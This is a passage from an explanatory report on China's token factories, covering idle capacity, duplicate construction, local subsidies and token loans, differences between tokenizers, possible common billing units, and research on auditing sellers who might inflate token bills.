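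Caching can also make a factory look more productive than it is. If the operator counts cached tokens as output, a factory serving agents that reread the same files will report far more tokens than a factory with identical chips generating long answers to short questions.

### What idle chips cost

A token factory's largest cost is the depreciation of its chips, which lose value even when idle. Huang Yu, a computer scientist at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, puts depreciation at 60–70% of total cost and electricity at about 10%, according to Yan and Huang Ailin. Operators can't store output for later, so any capacity left idle is lost.

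Imagine a factory with fixed costs of 1.4 million yuan a day and a capacity of 1.4 trillion tokens a day. The costs are invented. The fixed cost per million tokens depends entirely on how much of the capacity customers use:

| Share of capacity used | Tokens a day | Fixed cost per million tokens (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 trillion | 1.00 |
| 50% | 700 billion | 2.00 |
| 30% | 420 billion | 3.33 |
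| 10% | 140 billion | 10.00 |

Suppose three neighbouring cities each build this factory, but their combined demand can fill only one. Together, the factories' fixed costs are 4.2 million yuan a day for the same 1.4 trillion tokens, or 3 yuan per million tokens instead of 1. This is the simplest form of duplicate construction, and it can happen even if all three factories are excellent.

Once the chips are in place, each owner is better off selling tokens at any price above the small extra cost of running them than leaving them idle. Competition could therefore push the price customers pay below 3 yuan, and investors, banks or city governments would then absorb the losses. Low token prices can be a sign of overbuilding as well as of efficiency.

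### Stated capacity and actual output

The Beijing factory shows how hard it is to tell from public figures whether a plant is busy. The Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's *Beijing's First Token Factory Officially Put into Operation* (2026) gives a first-phase capacity of 1.4 trillion tokens a day and a long-term goal of 10 trillion. On 29 June, development zone officials said capacity had already passed 1.4 trillion, according to *Beijing Daily*'s *北京首座词元工厂日产1.4万亿词元* (2026).

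Three months later, the same newspaper reported that the factory could then produce 300 billion to 500 billion tokens a day and would reach 1.4 trillion by the end of the year. In mid-October, the *Economic Information Daily* repeated the range of 300 billion to 500 billion, while Xinhua reported that same week that the first phase had a capacity of up to 1.4 trillion.

The factory is probably not about 70% idle, even though the lower range is only 21–36% of 1.4 trillion. The September report gives 1.4 trillion as a target for December, which suggests that the June figure was the design capacity and that the operator had not yet installed or tuned all the equipment. Even the lower range is an estimate of what the factory can make, and the reports do not include the number of tokens customers bought.

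They also don't specify which tokens count. In the example bill in the first section, only 3,000 of the 23,000 tokens were output. With the same mix, a factory could reach 1.4 trillion tokens a day while generating about 180 billion output tokens.

Figures for other factories are mostly planned amounts. The computer maker Lenovo announced a factory in Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing, with about 100 megawatts of power and an output of more than 2 quadrillion tokens a year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Lenovo to Build First Prototype Token Plant in Zhangjiakou* (2026). A factory in Changzhou, in eastern China, will run on clean power and is expected to produce 60 trillion tokens a year, Shen (2026) reports in *Changzhou says it is building China's first city-level green token factory*. The operator of the Beijing factory and China Telecom plan to build another in Hainan in phases,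 the *Shanghai Securities News* reported in September. The table converts these figures to daily amounts.

| Location | Announced capacity | Tokens a day | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 1.4 trillion a day (first phase) | 1.4 trillion | Running; able to make 300–500 billion a day in September |
| Zhangjiakou | Over 2 quadrillion a year | 5.5 trillion | Planned for 2027 |
| Hainan | 1 trillion a day | 1 trillion | Planned in phases |
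| Changzhou | 60 trillion a year | 0.16 trillion | Under construction in July |

Together these four would make about 8 trillion tokens a day, less than 2% of the 500 trillion that the country used daily in June by the higher official count. They could hardly create a national glut, but half their capacity could still go unused if customers preferred to buy from the big model developers, such as ByteDance, whose Doubao model alone handles 180 trillion tokens a day.

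Lenovo's plan also shows that "capacity" can mean either peak rate or planned output. The company gives a peak rate of 200 million tokens a second, IT之家 reported, which would be 17 trillion a day if the plant could sustain it. The annual target averages about a third of that per day. Demand is uneven, and a plant has to be large enough for busy hours, so running well below the peak rate is not necessarily wasteful.

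The same plan allows a rough estimate of electricity costs. Running at 100 megawatts all day uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.44 kilowatt-hours per million tokens if Lenovo meets its output target. At an assumed price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about 0.18 yuan. If electricity is a tenth of total cost, as Huang Yu estimates, a million tokens would cost about 1.8 yuan to make.

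Chengdu's "factory", by contrast, is a public platform that the city launched with China Telecom on 23 September. It pools computing power from several suppliers and sells tokens through a common interface (Chen Yufang, 2026, *成都首个Token工厂亮相*). Chen's report gives no output figure, and the platform may do more to bring customers to existing machines than to add new ones. Because the word "factory" covers both kinds of project, the number of token factories is a poor measure of how much computing capacity China is building.

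### Why so many places want one

Local governments have strong reasons to build token factories. Ya'an, like most cities in western China, had relied on renting out machine rooms, a business with little added value. It has cheap hydropower, and a token factory could help it earn more from that power. In October, Jiangxi province announced its first token factory, a joint project between a development zone's investment company and China Mobile, *Science and Technology Daily* reported. Fujian's first went online on 3 November, according to Fuzhou News.

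The most detailed local policy is Beijing's action plan for 2026–28, which two city departments published on 18 September. Its ten measures cover building factories, research, quality testing, platforms for distributing tokens, the use of agents, services abroad and the training of "token engineers". The city will draw up a grading standard for token factories and promises land, energy quotas and network connections, with extra support for leading factories, Xinhua reported. The plan also encourages banks to develop products for computing infrastructure and offer companies medium- and long-term credit, according to China News Service.

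Zhang Jinrui, an official at Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, told *Beijing Daily* that the city's strength lies in turning computing power into tokens, because so many model developers are based there. The city intends to buy computing power on the market from neighbouring Hebei, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia. This is one way to avoid duplication, and would let Beijing expand without putting every machine inside the city. Zhang's colleague Chen Guangming said the government would not set token prices.

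Other places offer similar help:

- Sichuan supports computing parks that build token factories, under a policy that Yicai reported in August.
- Chengdu has proposed up to 100 million yuan a year in token vouchers, with a limit of 2 million yuan for each recipient, Yan and Huang Ailin report.
- Anhui plans very large computing clusters in Hefei and Wuhu and will refund 30% of what its cities pay out in data vouchers, according to 安徽新闻网's *安徽推出15条举措培育壮大"词元"产业生态* (2026).

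Vouchers subsidise customers, so they can help existing token factories use their capacity, while support for construction adds capacity whether or not there are customers for it. A city that offers both may find it hard to tell how much demand would exist without the vouchers.

Anhui also encourages banks to offer "token loans", Xinhua reported. For these loans, the bank uses a company's token records as part of the evidence that it can repay. *People's Daily* describes a marketing company in Guangzhou, in Guangdong province, that took out a three-year token loan of 3 million yuan. The company had to pay for tokens in advance while its clients paid late, and in the past its founder had to offer a home as security. The Bank of China branch involved had approved 28 million yuan of token loans by September, with a limit of 30 million for each borrower. The district government pays part of the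 interest, up to 2 million yuan a year for each company, according to *Securities Daily*.

The early borrowers are mostly small companies, including makers of short dramas and AI tools, so these loans probably do more to raise demand for tokens than to fund construction. Bank staff told *People's Daily* they worry that companies can inflate their token use by sending pointless requests, so Bank of China checks token records against contracts and payments. Xie Baojian, a finance researcher at Jinan University, pointed out that there are no uniform rules for counting tokens and no neutral auditors. A *People's Daily* commentary warned banks that heavy token use does not prove a company is innovative.

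### Shortage and waste at the same time

The government was worried about duplication in AI before the current enthusiasm for token factories. In August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI, Fortune reported. Xi Jinping had cautioned against excessive local investment in AI a month earlier. Policymakers wanted to avoid a repeat of the overcapacity in electric vehicles, which contributed to falling prices. Liu's November 2026 promise applies the same concern to tokens, in similar words.

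Neither Fortune's report nor the published text of Liu's speech gives a figure for idle computing capacity, but remarks promoting token factories suggest that some capacity is idle. Wang Hongwei, a management professor at Tongji University, said the factories would "fully revitalize" existing computing resources, and Chen Hui said they could help absorb the capacity of Sichuan's public computing centres.

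The evidence of a shortage is more specific. Chen Hui said key equipment was so scarce that buyers could not get it even at the quoted price. According to Yan and Huang Ailin, a 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that the gap between supply and demand was widening and pushing up the price of computing services. They also cite the property company JLL, which found that 57% of computing centre projects worldwide ran more than three months late in 2025.

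National figures also suggest that demand has grown faster than supply. The *Economic Information Daily* reported that China's AI computing capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026, to about 2.8 times its earlier size. Daily token use rose at least fivefold, from just over 30 trillion to 175 trillion or 500 trillion, depending on the count. The comparison is imperfect because the token counts may differ in scope, better software gets more tokens from each chip, and companies use some of the capacity for training.

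A company can fail to find the chips it wants while machines elsewhere sit idle, because computing centres are not interchangeable. A centre full of older chips may lack the memory to run the newest models efficiently. Another may have suitable chips but no engineers who can tune them, or no customers who know it exists. The *Economic Information Daily* lists scattered computing sites and poor records of available capacity among the industry's problems.

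A shortage can also turn into a surplus, because cities that order chips during the same shortage will receive them at roughly the same time. Average delivery times for key equipment have reached 33 weeks, according to JLL. The shortage may already be easing for some buyers. Yicai reported in September that a Zhipu executive saw the company's computing bottleneck loosening.

The shortage of good chips makes duplication more harmful in one respect, because badly run centres buy chips that better operators then cannot get.

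### Could standards prevent wasteful building?

Liu's promises on standards and on duplicate construction are most plausibly linked through information about capacity and use. A metering standard could require operators to report separately how many tokens a factory is designed to make, how many it can make now and how many paying customers have used. For the Beijing factory, those figures would show whether the gap between 1.4 trillion and 300–500 billion tokens comes from a shortage of equipment or customers.

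Quality tests, such as the performance benchmark released with that factory, would expose renamed data centres and let customers compare factories and move to the better ones. A Guangming Online commentary argues that judging facilities by how many useful tokens they produce, instead of how many chips they have, will push the industry towards efficiency.

Such information matters most if someone with money or authority acts on it. A bank could refuse to lend to a factory without verified sales, and a city could base land and energy quotas on those sales. Chengdu has the beginnings of such a system, since it wants to use data from its platform when deciding on major projects.

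Standards cannot determine how many factories a region needs. All three factories in the earlier example could count tokens accurately and get the top rating for speed, yet two-thirds of their combined capacity would still be unnecessary. Actual output can also be tested only after the owner has bought the chips, which are the largest expense.

A poorly designed standard could even encourage more building. Beijing's plan names five criteria for grading factories: the number of models they support, throughput, the delay before the first token, the cache hit rate and energy efficiency. The list is open-ended, but it does not include the share of capacity that customers use. A city could therefore build a highly rated factory with few customers, and the rating might help attract more investment.

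Chen Guangming says users still waste tokens, and he expects evaluation to reduce that waste. That would make existing factories more useful. But preventing unnecessary ones requires control over permits, land, energy and credit. For now, Beijing and several provinces are using some of those powers to encourage construction.

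## Why can two token counts not be compared directly?

Each family of models splits text into tokens with its own tokenizer, so two sellers can process the same text, count its tokens honestly and still report different numbers. Yet owners of token factories, sellers of AI services and government statisticians all state amounts in tokens as if a token were a fixed quantity.

Ordinary shoppers now face this problem too. *Legal Daily* reported in *统一计量口径守护AI消费权益* (2026) that online shops sold tokens as a separate product category for the first time during the Singles' Day sales in November 2026. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that the token is not a uniform or neutral unit, because each provider defines its own. This makes it hard for buyers to compare two packages by token count alone.

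### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding or a variant of it, according to Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch brought the method into machine translation in 2016. It builds a vocabulary of text pieces from a large sample of writing:

1. Start with a vocabulary that contains only single characters or bytes.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs in the sample.
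3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new piece and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer wants.

Suppose the sample contains "low" five times, "newer" three times, "lower" twice and "log" once. The first three rounds go like this:

| Round | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o | 8 | lo |
| 2 | lo + w | 7 | low |
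| 3 | e + r | 5 | er |

To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. If the designer stops after round 2, "lower" becomes "low", "e" and "r", which is three tokens. If the designer stops after round 3, it becomes "low" and "er", which is two. At the same price per token, a seller using the round 2 tokenizer charges 50% more for the same word.

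Real vocabularies are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 50,257 entries in 2019, and Google's Gemma 3 had 262,145 in 2025. Vocabularies also differ in which pieces they contain, because that depends on the sample. When Gubler ran several tokenizers on two megabytes of Chinese web text, the one for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about 42,000 different tokens, while GPT-2's used 6,500.

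Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so a tokenizer that had not learned to merge the bytes of Chinese characters would need three tokens for one of these characters. One trained on plenty of Chinese can fit a whole two-character word into one token. In Baidu's guide *模型token计算说明* (2025), DeepSeek's tokenizer splits the 13-character string "开源模型token计算说明" into five tokens, probably one for each of the four Chinese words and one for the English word.

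### From price per token to price per character

To compare two price lists, a buyer needs to know how many tokens each seller counts for the same text:

price per character = price per token × tokens per character

The table applies this to two invented sellers.

| Seller | Price per million tokens (yuan) | Tokens per character | Price per million characters (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
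| B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.44 |

B's listed price per token is 20% lower than A's, but B charges 20% more for the same text. B would have to cut its price to 1.33 yuan per million tokens to charge the same as A.

Either the tokenizer or the price per token can account for most of a difference in cost. *The African Language Tax* (2026) also separates the two. For a busy chat service in N'Ko, a West African script, switching from OpenAI's current tokenizer and prices to those of Google's Gemma 4 would cut the yearly cost by 89%, almost entirely because of the lower price per token. For languages in the Ethiopic script, the tokenizer alone made a threefold difference.

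The formula works best for input, because both sellers receive the same text. Output is harder to compare because two models write answers of different lengths and may do different amounts of reasoning first. Wang Yuntao, the engineer at the state research institute, cites a media investigation in which several platforms ran the same model on a school puzzle about chickens and rabbits, and the highest token count was ten times the lowest. Platforms running the same model would normally use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer is unlikely to explain that gap. Hidden instructions or different amounts of reasoning are more likely causes, and a common unit for text would not remove either of them.

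### How much tokenizers differ

Researchers first studied these differences as a question of fairness between languages. In 2023 Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content. The same year, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues took an earlier comparison of what commercial services cost in English and Japanese and added 21 more languages. Those measurements predate the tokenizers now in use, and Chinese needs far fewer tokens today than the early work might suggest.

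The most useful recent test is in *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026), which ran seven current tokenizers on 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations. The last column of the table is the product of the other two. Where Serval gives the English count only as a range, 52,000 to 54,000, the table uses the midpoint.

| Tokenizer | Tokens for the English text | Chinese count relative to English | Tokens for the Chinese text |
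|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 53,000 | 0.95 | 50,000 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 53,000 | 1.03 | 55,000 |
| Google Gemma 3 | 53,000 | 1.09 | 58,000 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5) | 52,000 | 1.26 | 65,000 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 53,000 | 1.31 | 69,000 |
| Mistral Tekken | 54,000 | 1.40 | 75,000 |
| Anthropic Claude 5 | 84,000 | 1.15 | 97,000 |

The same Chinese news therefore takes almost twice as many tokens on Claude as on DeepSeek. The ratios in the middle column can mislead anyone comparing sellers. Claude needs about 50% more tokens than OpenAI for the Chinese text, yet its ratio is lower (1.15 against 1.26) because it also splits English into many more tokens.

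These counts cover only news. The Claude figures are also less certain, because Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer and says the counting service that Serval used gives estimates.

For a buyer in China, the differences among Chinese models probably matter more. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, sent the same 100 Chinese sentences to each model in one message and divided the number of characters by the input tokens that the seller reported. Their published ratios work out at these approximate numbers of tokens per Chinese character:

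- Moonshot's Kimi: 0.53
- DeepSeek: 0.57
- Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and 3.7: 0.61
- MiniMax M3: 0.67
- ByteDance's Seed 2.0: 0.74

ByteDance's model uses about 40% more tokens than Kimi for the same text, so ByteDance could charge a quarter less per token and its model would still cost more. The sample is short, and half of its sentences contain deliberate grammatical errors, so the exact figures may differ for ordinary prose. National statistics have the same problem as price lists, because a total that adds ByteDance's tokens to DeepSeek's mixes units that differ by nearly 30% even for plain Chinese text.

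A company can also change its tokenizer between versions. Burkert and colleagues report that a token holds 4.2 English characters on Claude 4.5 and 4.6, but 3.1 on Claude 4.7 and 4.8. Even if the listed price per token stayed the same, an English text would cost about 35% more on the newer models, while the cost of a Chinese text would barely change.

How much token counts differ between models depends on the language. *Legal Daily* cites people in the industry who say that counts for the same passage can vary by 20–50%, and the measurements for Chinese models fit that. Wang Yuntao writes that counts for the same sentence can differ several-fold. This is too high for Chinese, where the gap reaches about twofold, but in Serval's test Mistral's tokenizer produced about six times as many tokens as Google's for the Khmer translation.

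### Why there is no fixed exchange rate

The ratio between two tokenizers' counts depends on the text, so there is no fixed rate for converting, say, DeepSeek tokens into ByteDance tokens. *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) includes counts for GPT-2's tokenizer and GPT-4o's on several kinds of document. GPT-2's produced only 4% more tokens than GPT-4o's on general text, but 88% more on companies' filings to the US securities regulator.

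Even with a single tokenizer, the ratio of tokens to characters also varies with the text. DeepSeek's documentation, *Token 用量计算*, gives a rule of thumb of 0.6 tokens per Chinese character. The ratio is 0.57 for the sentences from *M-GATE* and, for DeepSeek's R1 model, about 0.65 for the web text in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). These differences are small enough for a rough budget, but a large customer with unusual documents should run its own test.

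Whether Chinese takes fewer tokens than English depends on the tokenizer. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a claim from a YouTube video with more than 2.6 million views that programmers can save 40% of their tokens by writing to AI models in Chinese. On 23 descriptions of software problems, Chinese took 8% fewer tokens than English with a tokenizer from the Chinese GLM models and 15% more with an older OpenAI one.

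A text can take about as many tokens in Chinese as in English because two effects roughly cancel out. *M-GATE* reports that DeepSeek's tokenizer uses about 2.7 times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English, but a Chinese translation has far fewer characters. Serval's Chinese-to-English token ratio of 0.95 implies about a third as many characters, although the two tests used different texts.

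Ren and colleagues also found that sellers' usage records did not count tokens the same way. For a task with many steps, MiniMax's input token counts were cumulative, covering the whole conversation so far, while the counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini covered only the latest request. The researchers therefore compared providers by the cost of each task. A metering standard could fix this mismatch without changing any tokenizer.

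### Images, sound and video

The software typically cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers that the model can process like a text token. If each square is 28 pixels wide, a picture of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels has 40 × 40 squares, or 1,600 tokens. Halving the width and height reduces the count to 400, whatever the picture shows. Some systems shrink large pictures first or merge neighbouring squares, so the same photograph can produce very different counts at different sellers. Baidu offers customers a calculator that gives the count for a particular image.

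The software usually cuts audio recordings into short slices of time, so the token count grows with the length of the recording. A minute of silence can produce as many tokens as a minute of speech.

The token count for a video depends on the size of the picture and the number of frames the model processes. If each frame takes 400 tokens, a model that processes one frame a second uses 24,000 tokens for a minute of video, while one that processes 24 frames a second uses 576,000. The second model may detect a quick movement that the first one misses, but for a lecture the extra frames add very little.

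These examples concern video that a customer sends to a model. The figure of 50,000 tokens per second that Liu Qiao, the producer in Guiyang, gave CCTV News is for making high-definition (1080p) video. By DeepSeek's rule of thumb, 50,000 tokens would also cover about 83,000 Chinese characters. A token total counts a second of a short drama and a text of that length as equal, though hardly anyone would say they contain the same amount of anything.

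Liu Qiao's figure is close to what a simple rule based on pixels would give. A 1080p frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. At one token for every 1,024 pixels, that makes 2,025 tokens a frame, or 48,600 for a second with 24 frames. It isn't clear whether the company's supplier uses such a rule, but the calculation shows how much depends on the settings:

| Format | Frames per second | Tokens per second under this rule |
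|---|---|---|
| 720p | 24 | 21,600 |
| 1080p | 24 | 48,600 |
| 1080p | 30 | 60,750 |

The figure cannot serve as a conversion rate between video and tokens because it describes one company's production at one resolution. Liu Qiao mentioned it while explaining that every stage of a drama uses tokens, from the script to the finished film, so it may include work other than generating the final pictures. A studio that throws away four clips for every one it keeps would use five times as many tokens per finished second as one that keeps everything. Another model could define its video tokens differently and produce the same clip with a tenth as many tokens, or ten times as many.

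### Four possible common units

A standards body could choose one public tokenizer as a reference and have every seller bill by its counts, whatever tokenizer the model uses internally. Customers could then repeat the count for any visible text on their own computers, even if the seller kept its own tokenizer secret. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) already uses a similar method to compare tokenizers. It divides each tokenizer's count by the number of tokens that GPT-4o's tokenizer needs for the English version, because dividing by each tokenizer's own English count would make one that handles English badly look better than it is.

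Even if bills used a reference tokenizer, the seller's costs would still depend on the model's own tokens. The seller could adjust its price for the average difference, but some documents are far from average, as the securities filings show, and customers who sent them would pay too much or too little. A fixed vocabulary also has gaps. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that a Brazilian tokenizer replaced up to half of the text in some non-Latin scripts with a marker for unknown text, so a bill based on that count would have been far too low. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes avoid this problem, but they can split unfamiliar scripts very finely. A reference tokenizer would also need a separate rule for pictures and sound.

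Sellers can charge by the character instead of the token, since anyone can count characters. Google, one of the largest sellers, used to do this for its older Gemini models but switched to tokens with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, according to Firebase's *計算 Gemini 模型的符記和可計費的字元*, a guide for app developers.

The main drawback of measuring tokens per character is that a character carries different amounts of meaning in different scripts. Measuring per byte does not solve this, and the choice between the two can reverse a comparison. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Bangla used fewer tokens per byte than English (1.11 against 1.45) but about twice as many per character (2.93 against 1.45). Both results are correct, because a Bangla character took up 2.64 bytes on average in that test.

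Characters would work better as a billing unit in a market where most text is Chinese than they do internationally, but they would still not reflect differences in cost. Suppose a seller charges 1.2 yuan per million characters because ordinary text takes 0.6 tokens per character, which earns it 2 yuan per million tokens. A customer who sends lists of rare names at 1.5 tokens per character pays only 0.8 yuan per million tokens, and other customers make up the difference. Pictures have no characters, and the number of bytes in a photograph depends on how much the file is compressed.

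A seller could charge for computation, measured as the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. A common approximation is two operations per token for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 10 billion parameters per token performs about 20 billion operations for each token, and one that uses 100 billion performs about 200 billion. This unit would put text, images and video on one scale, and it would show the tenfold difference between these two models even when their token counts are the same.

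However, customers cannot observe these operations, and a unit based on them would reward waste. If an engineer halved the arithmetic needed to answer a question, the seller's revenue from that answer would halve unless it raised its price. Counting operations is also an incomplete measure of cost, because it leaves out the time chips spend loading data from memory and ignores the fact that operations on less precise numbers cost less. Computation is probably more useful for planning data centres than for billing.

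Each seller could keep its own tokenizer and publish how many tokens it counts for a standard set of material, such as a news article, a contract, a customer conversation, computer code, a photograph and a short video. Buyers could then multiply each count by the seller's price per token and compare the results for the material most like their own.

DeepSeek already does part of this. It publishes approximate ratios for Chinese and English, warns that they vary between models, and lets customers download the tokenizer to count text themselves. A company with a secret tokenizer could publish its own ratios without revealing how the tokenizer works.

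Sellers could try to game the test, because the text a tokenizer is trained on strongly affects its counts. When Serval trained small tokenizers on English alone, French needed about 80% more tokens than English. When a quarter of the training text was French, the gap fell to 17%. A company that knew the test texts could train its next tokenizer on similar ones, making its service look cheaper than most customers would find it. Regularly replacing some of the test texts would limit this.

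This last option seems the most practical for billing. It would not require any company to rebuild a model, it can cover pictures and video, and it keeps the bill close to the seller's costs. It also fits what Liu Liehong said about data in July, when he expressed a preference for common rules over a single format. Its weakness is that a buyer gets several conversion figures instead of one, but any single figure would be wrong for many documents.

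### Is a token like a kilowatt-hour?

The size of a token depends on software that the seller chose, even under the shared name *ciyuan*. Xinhua compared the token to the kilowatt-hour, but a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules whichever company supplies it.

A company that moves its Chinese documents from Kimi to ByteDance's model needs about 40% more tokens to input the same text. Kilowatt-hours don't vary this way between suppliers, so a factory that switches power companies needs the same number to run the same machines.

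Two token counts cannot be compared directly because sellers do not agree on what one token is. Some critics of the comparison also point out that tokens vary in usefulness. This is true but a weak objection, because the same holds for electricity. A kilowatt-hour produces far more light in an LED lamp than in an old bulb, but that does not make the meter wrong.

In *对话国家数研院王威：衡量词元价值，应更关注实际产出效能*, Li Ling (2026) of *Southern Metropolis Daily* asked Wang Wei, a colleague of Hu Jianbo at the national institute for data research, why tokens do not have a stable price like electricity. Wang said that tokens are metered and priced differently, partly because the computing power behind a token varies with the model and the task. He said the comparison with electricity still helps people understand a service that companies supply centrally and customers use on demand. In September the framework for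 measuring token production and consumption was still under study, and Wang called for more research on basic metering standards.

Comparing token counts works best within a single version of a single model, where the same text always gives the same number of tokens as long as the hidden additions stay the same. A customer can compare this month's use with last month's, and an inspector with access to the tokenizer can check the count.

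Coal is a closer parallel than electricity. A tonne of good coal gives more heat than a tonne of poor coal, so Chinese statisticians convert both into "standard coal", which contains 7,000 kilocalories per kilogram. Published conversions could make text tokens comparable in a similar way, both on price lists and in the national total. But the coal conversion is based on heat, which everyone can measure, while a token conversion would depend on which reference texts somebody chose. No choice of text would establish how many Chinese characters are equivalent to a second of video.

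## Can a customer verify a token bill?

A customer can usually check only a small part of a token bill. The seller runs the model, counts the tokens and sends the invoice, while the customer sees the answer and a usage record that the seller wrote. In the first section's example bill of 0.04 yuan, the customer could fully recount only the visible answer, which makes up a fifth of the charge.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Share of the charge | What the customer can check |
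|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 5,000 | 25% | The text the customer sent, but not instructions the seller added |
| Cached input | 15,000 | 15% | The length of the repeated text, but not how much of it came from the cache |
| Hidden reasoning | 2,000 | 40% | Nothing |
| Visible answer | 1,000 | 20% | The full count, if the seller publishes its tokenizer |

Economists call this moral hazard, because one side can profit from actions the other cannot observe. Researchers have shown in some detail how a dishonest seller could exploit it, but there is much less evidence about what sellers actually do.

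### One text, two token counts

A seller can inflate even the token count for the visible answer, because a tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several valid ways to split the same text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could instead report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, and the customer would see the same word.

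Their model of the seller's incentive comes down to one line:

profit = (p × reported tokens) − (c × generated tokens) − cost of misreporting

A seller's costs depend on the tokens its model generates, so each extra token it bills is almost pure profit. Competition can strengthen the temptation to overcount. A seller could advertise a price 20% below a rival's, overstate its token count by 25%, and earn the same from each answer while taking the rival's customers.

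Anyone could easily spot crude cheating by running a public tokenizer on the answer. DeepSeek usually uses 0.6 tokens per Chinese character, so a seller that reported every character as a separate token would raise the count by two-thirds. But the seller could reply that the model really did split the text unusually. This sometimes happens, because a model picks each token partly at random from several likely candidates.

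The researchers therefore considered a stricter arrangement, in which the seller also discloses how likely the model was to pick each token. The customer could then reject any split that contains a very unlikely token. The researchers proved that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

A dishonest seller can still overcharge by reporting any split longer than the real one. The researchers wrote a simple program to find longer splits and tried it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the overcharge reached 11.2% when the model could choose from a very wide range of tokens. It fell to 1.8% and then 0.28% as they narrowed the range. The extra revenue could exceed the computing cost of checking that a false split looked plausible.

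The 11.2% is a poor guide to ordinary bills. The researchers set the model to be unusually random, as a writer might for fiction. A company that uses a model to extract figures from invoices would normally choose a less random setting, which allows fewer false splits. The sellers were also simulated, so the result shows only that this kind of overcharging is possible.

Three of the four researchers then designed a way to catch it, which Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) describe in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*. An auditor sends the seller a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the text should have taken. A running score starts at 1, and after each answer the auditor multiplies it by

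1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens)

The weight λ is small, 0.07 for the Llama model. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the seller. With an honest seller, the differences average zero, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20. If every report is three tokens too long, the score grows by 21% with each answer and, ignoring random variation, passes 20 after 16 answers. With one extra token per answer, it takes 45 answers.

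In experiments, the method caught simulated cheats within about 70 answers. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each of three honest sellers. The auditor needs the model's probabilities, which anyone can calculate for a model with public weights. For a closed model, the seller would have to grant access, probably under pressure from a regulator.

Because the score measures a seller's overall pattern, errors in opposite directions can offset each other in it even when the customer pays far too much in total. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated seller that overcharged by about 51% across 1,000 answers without triggering the alarm. An auditor would therefore have to check individual bills as well.

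### Would charging by the character remove the incentive?

Artola Velasco and colleagues prefer removing the seller's incentive to misreport tokens over trying to detect misreporting. If two ways of splitting the same text can earn different amounts, the seller has a reason to report the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, the price must depend only on the text. The researchers also assume that the charge is the sum of the prices of the individual tokens. Since any character can be a token, the price of a word must then equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, the charge is the number of characters times that price.

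The argument is valid, but the seller's costs still depend on tokens. The researchers suggest multiplying the old price per token by the average number of tokens per character, which keeps the seller's average profit margin unchanged. The margin on a particular answer then works out as

margin = 1 − (1 − m) × (tokens per character in this answer ÷ average tokens per character)

where m is the margin under token pricing. A seller with a 20% margin loses money on any answer that needs more than 1.25 times the average number of tokens per character. With a 60% margin, the limit is 2.5 times.

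With the Llama model, 92.4% of answers stayed profitable at the 20% margin and 94.1% at the 60% margin. These figures are so close that most of the loss-making answers must have needed more than 2.5 times the average. They included answers to prompts in languages other than English.

A seller might tolerate losses on 6–8% of answers if its mix of customers stayed the same, but the mix would probably change. If rivals kept charging by the token, customers whose text uses many tokens per character would move to the seller that charged by the character, and customers whose text uses few would leave it. The calculation also counts only the energy that the chips use, which costs far less than the chips themselves. Generating more tokens also takes more chip time, so a seller that looks profitable on energy alone may have little margin to cover expensive answers.

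Charging by the character also stops only one kind of overcharging. Customers can't count the characters in hidden reasoning, just as they can't count its tokens, and the seller can still make the model wordier, as the researchers acknowledge.

A simpler fix would keep the token as the billing unit. The seller could publish its tokenizer, and the contract could base the bill on that tokenizer's standard count for the final text, even if the model generated the text with a different split. The charge would again depend only on the text, so the seller would gain nothing by reporting a false split. The researchers' proof does not rule this out, because it covers only charges that add up the prices of the tokens in the seller's report. This charge would track the seller's costs more closely than a charge per character, and a customer could reproduce it on a laptop. It would work only for visible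 text, and the seller would have to announce any change of tokenizer in advance.

### Checking reasoning that the customer cannot see

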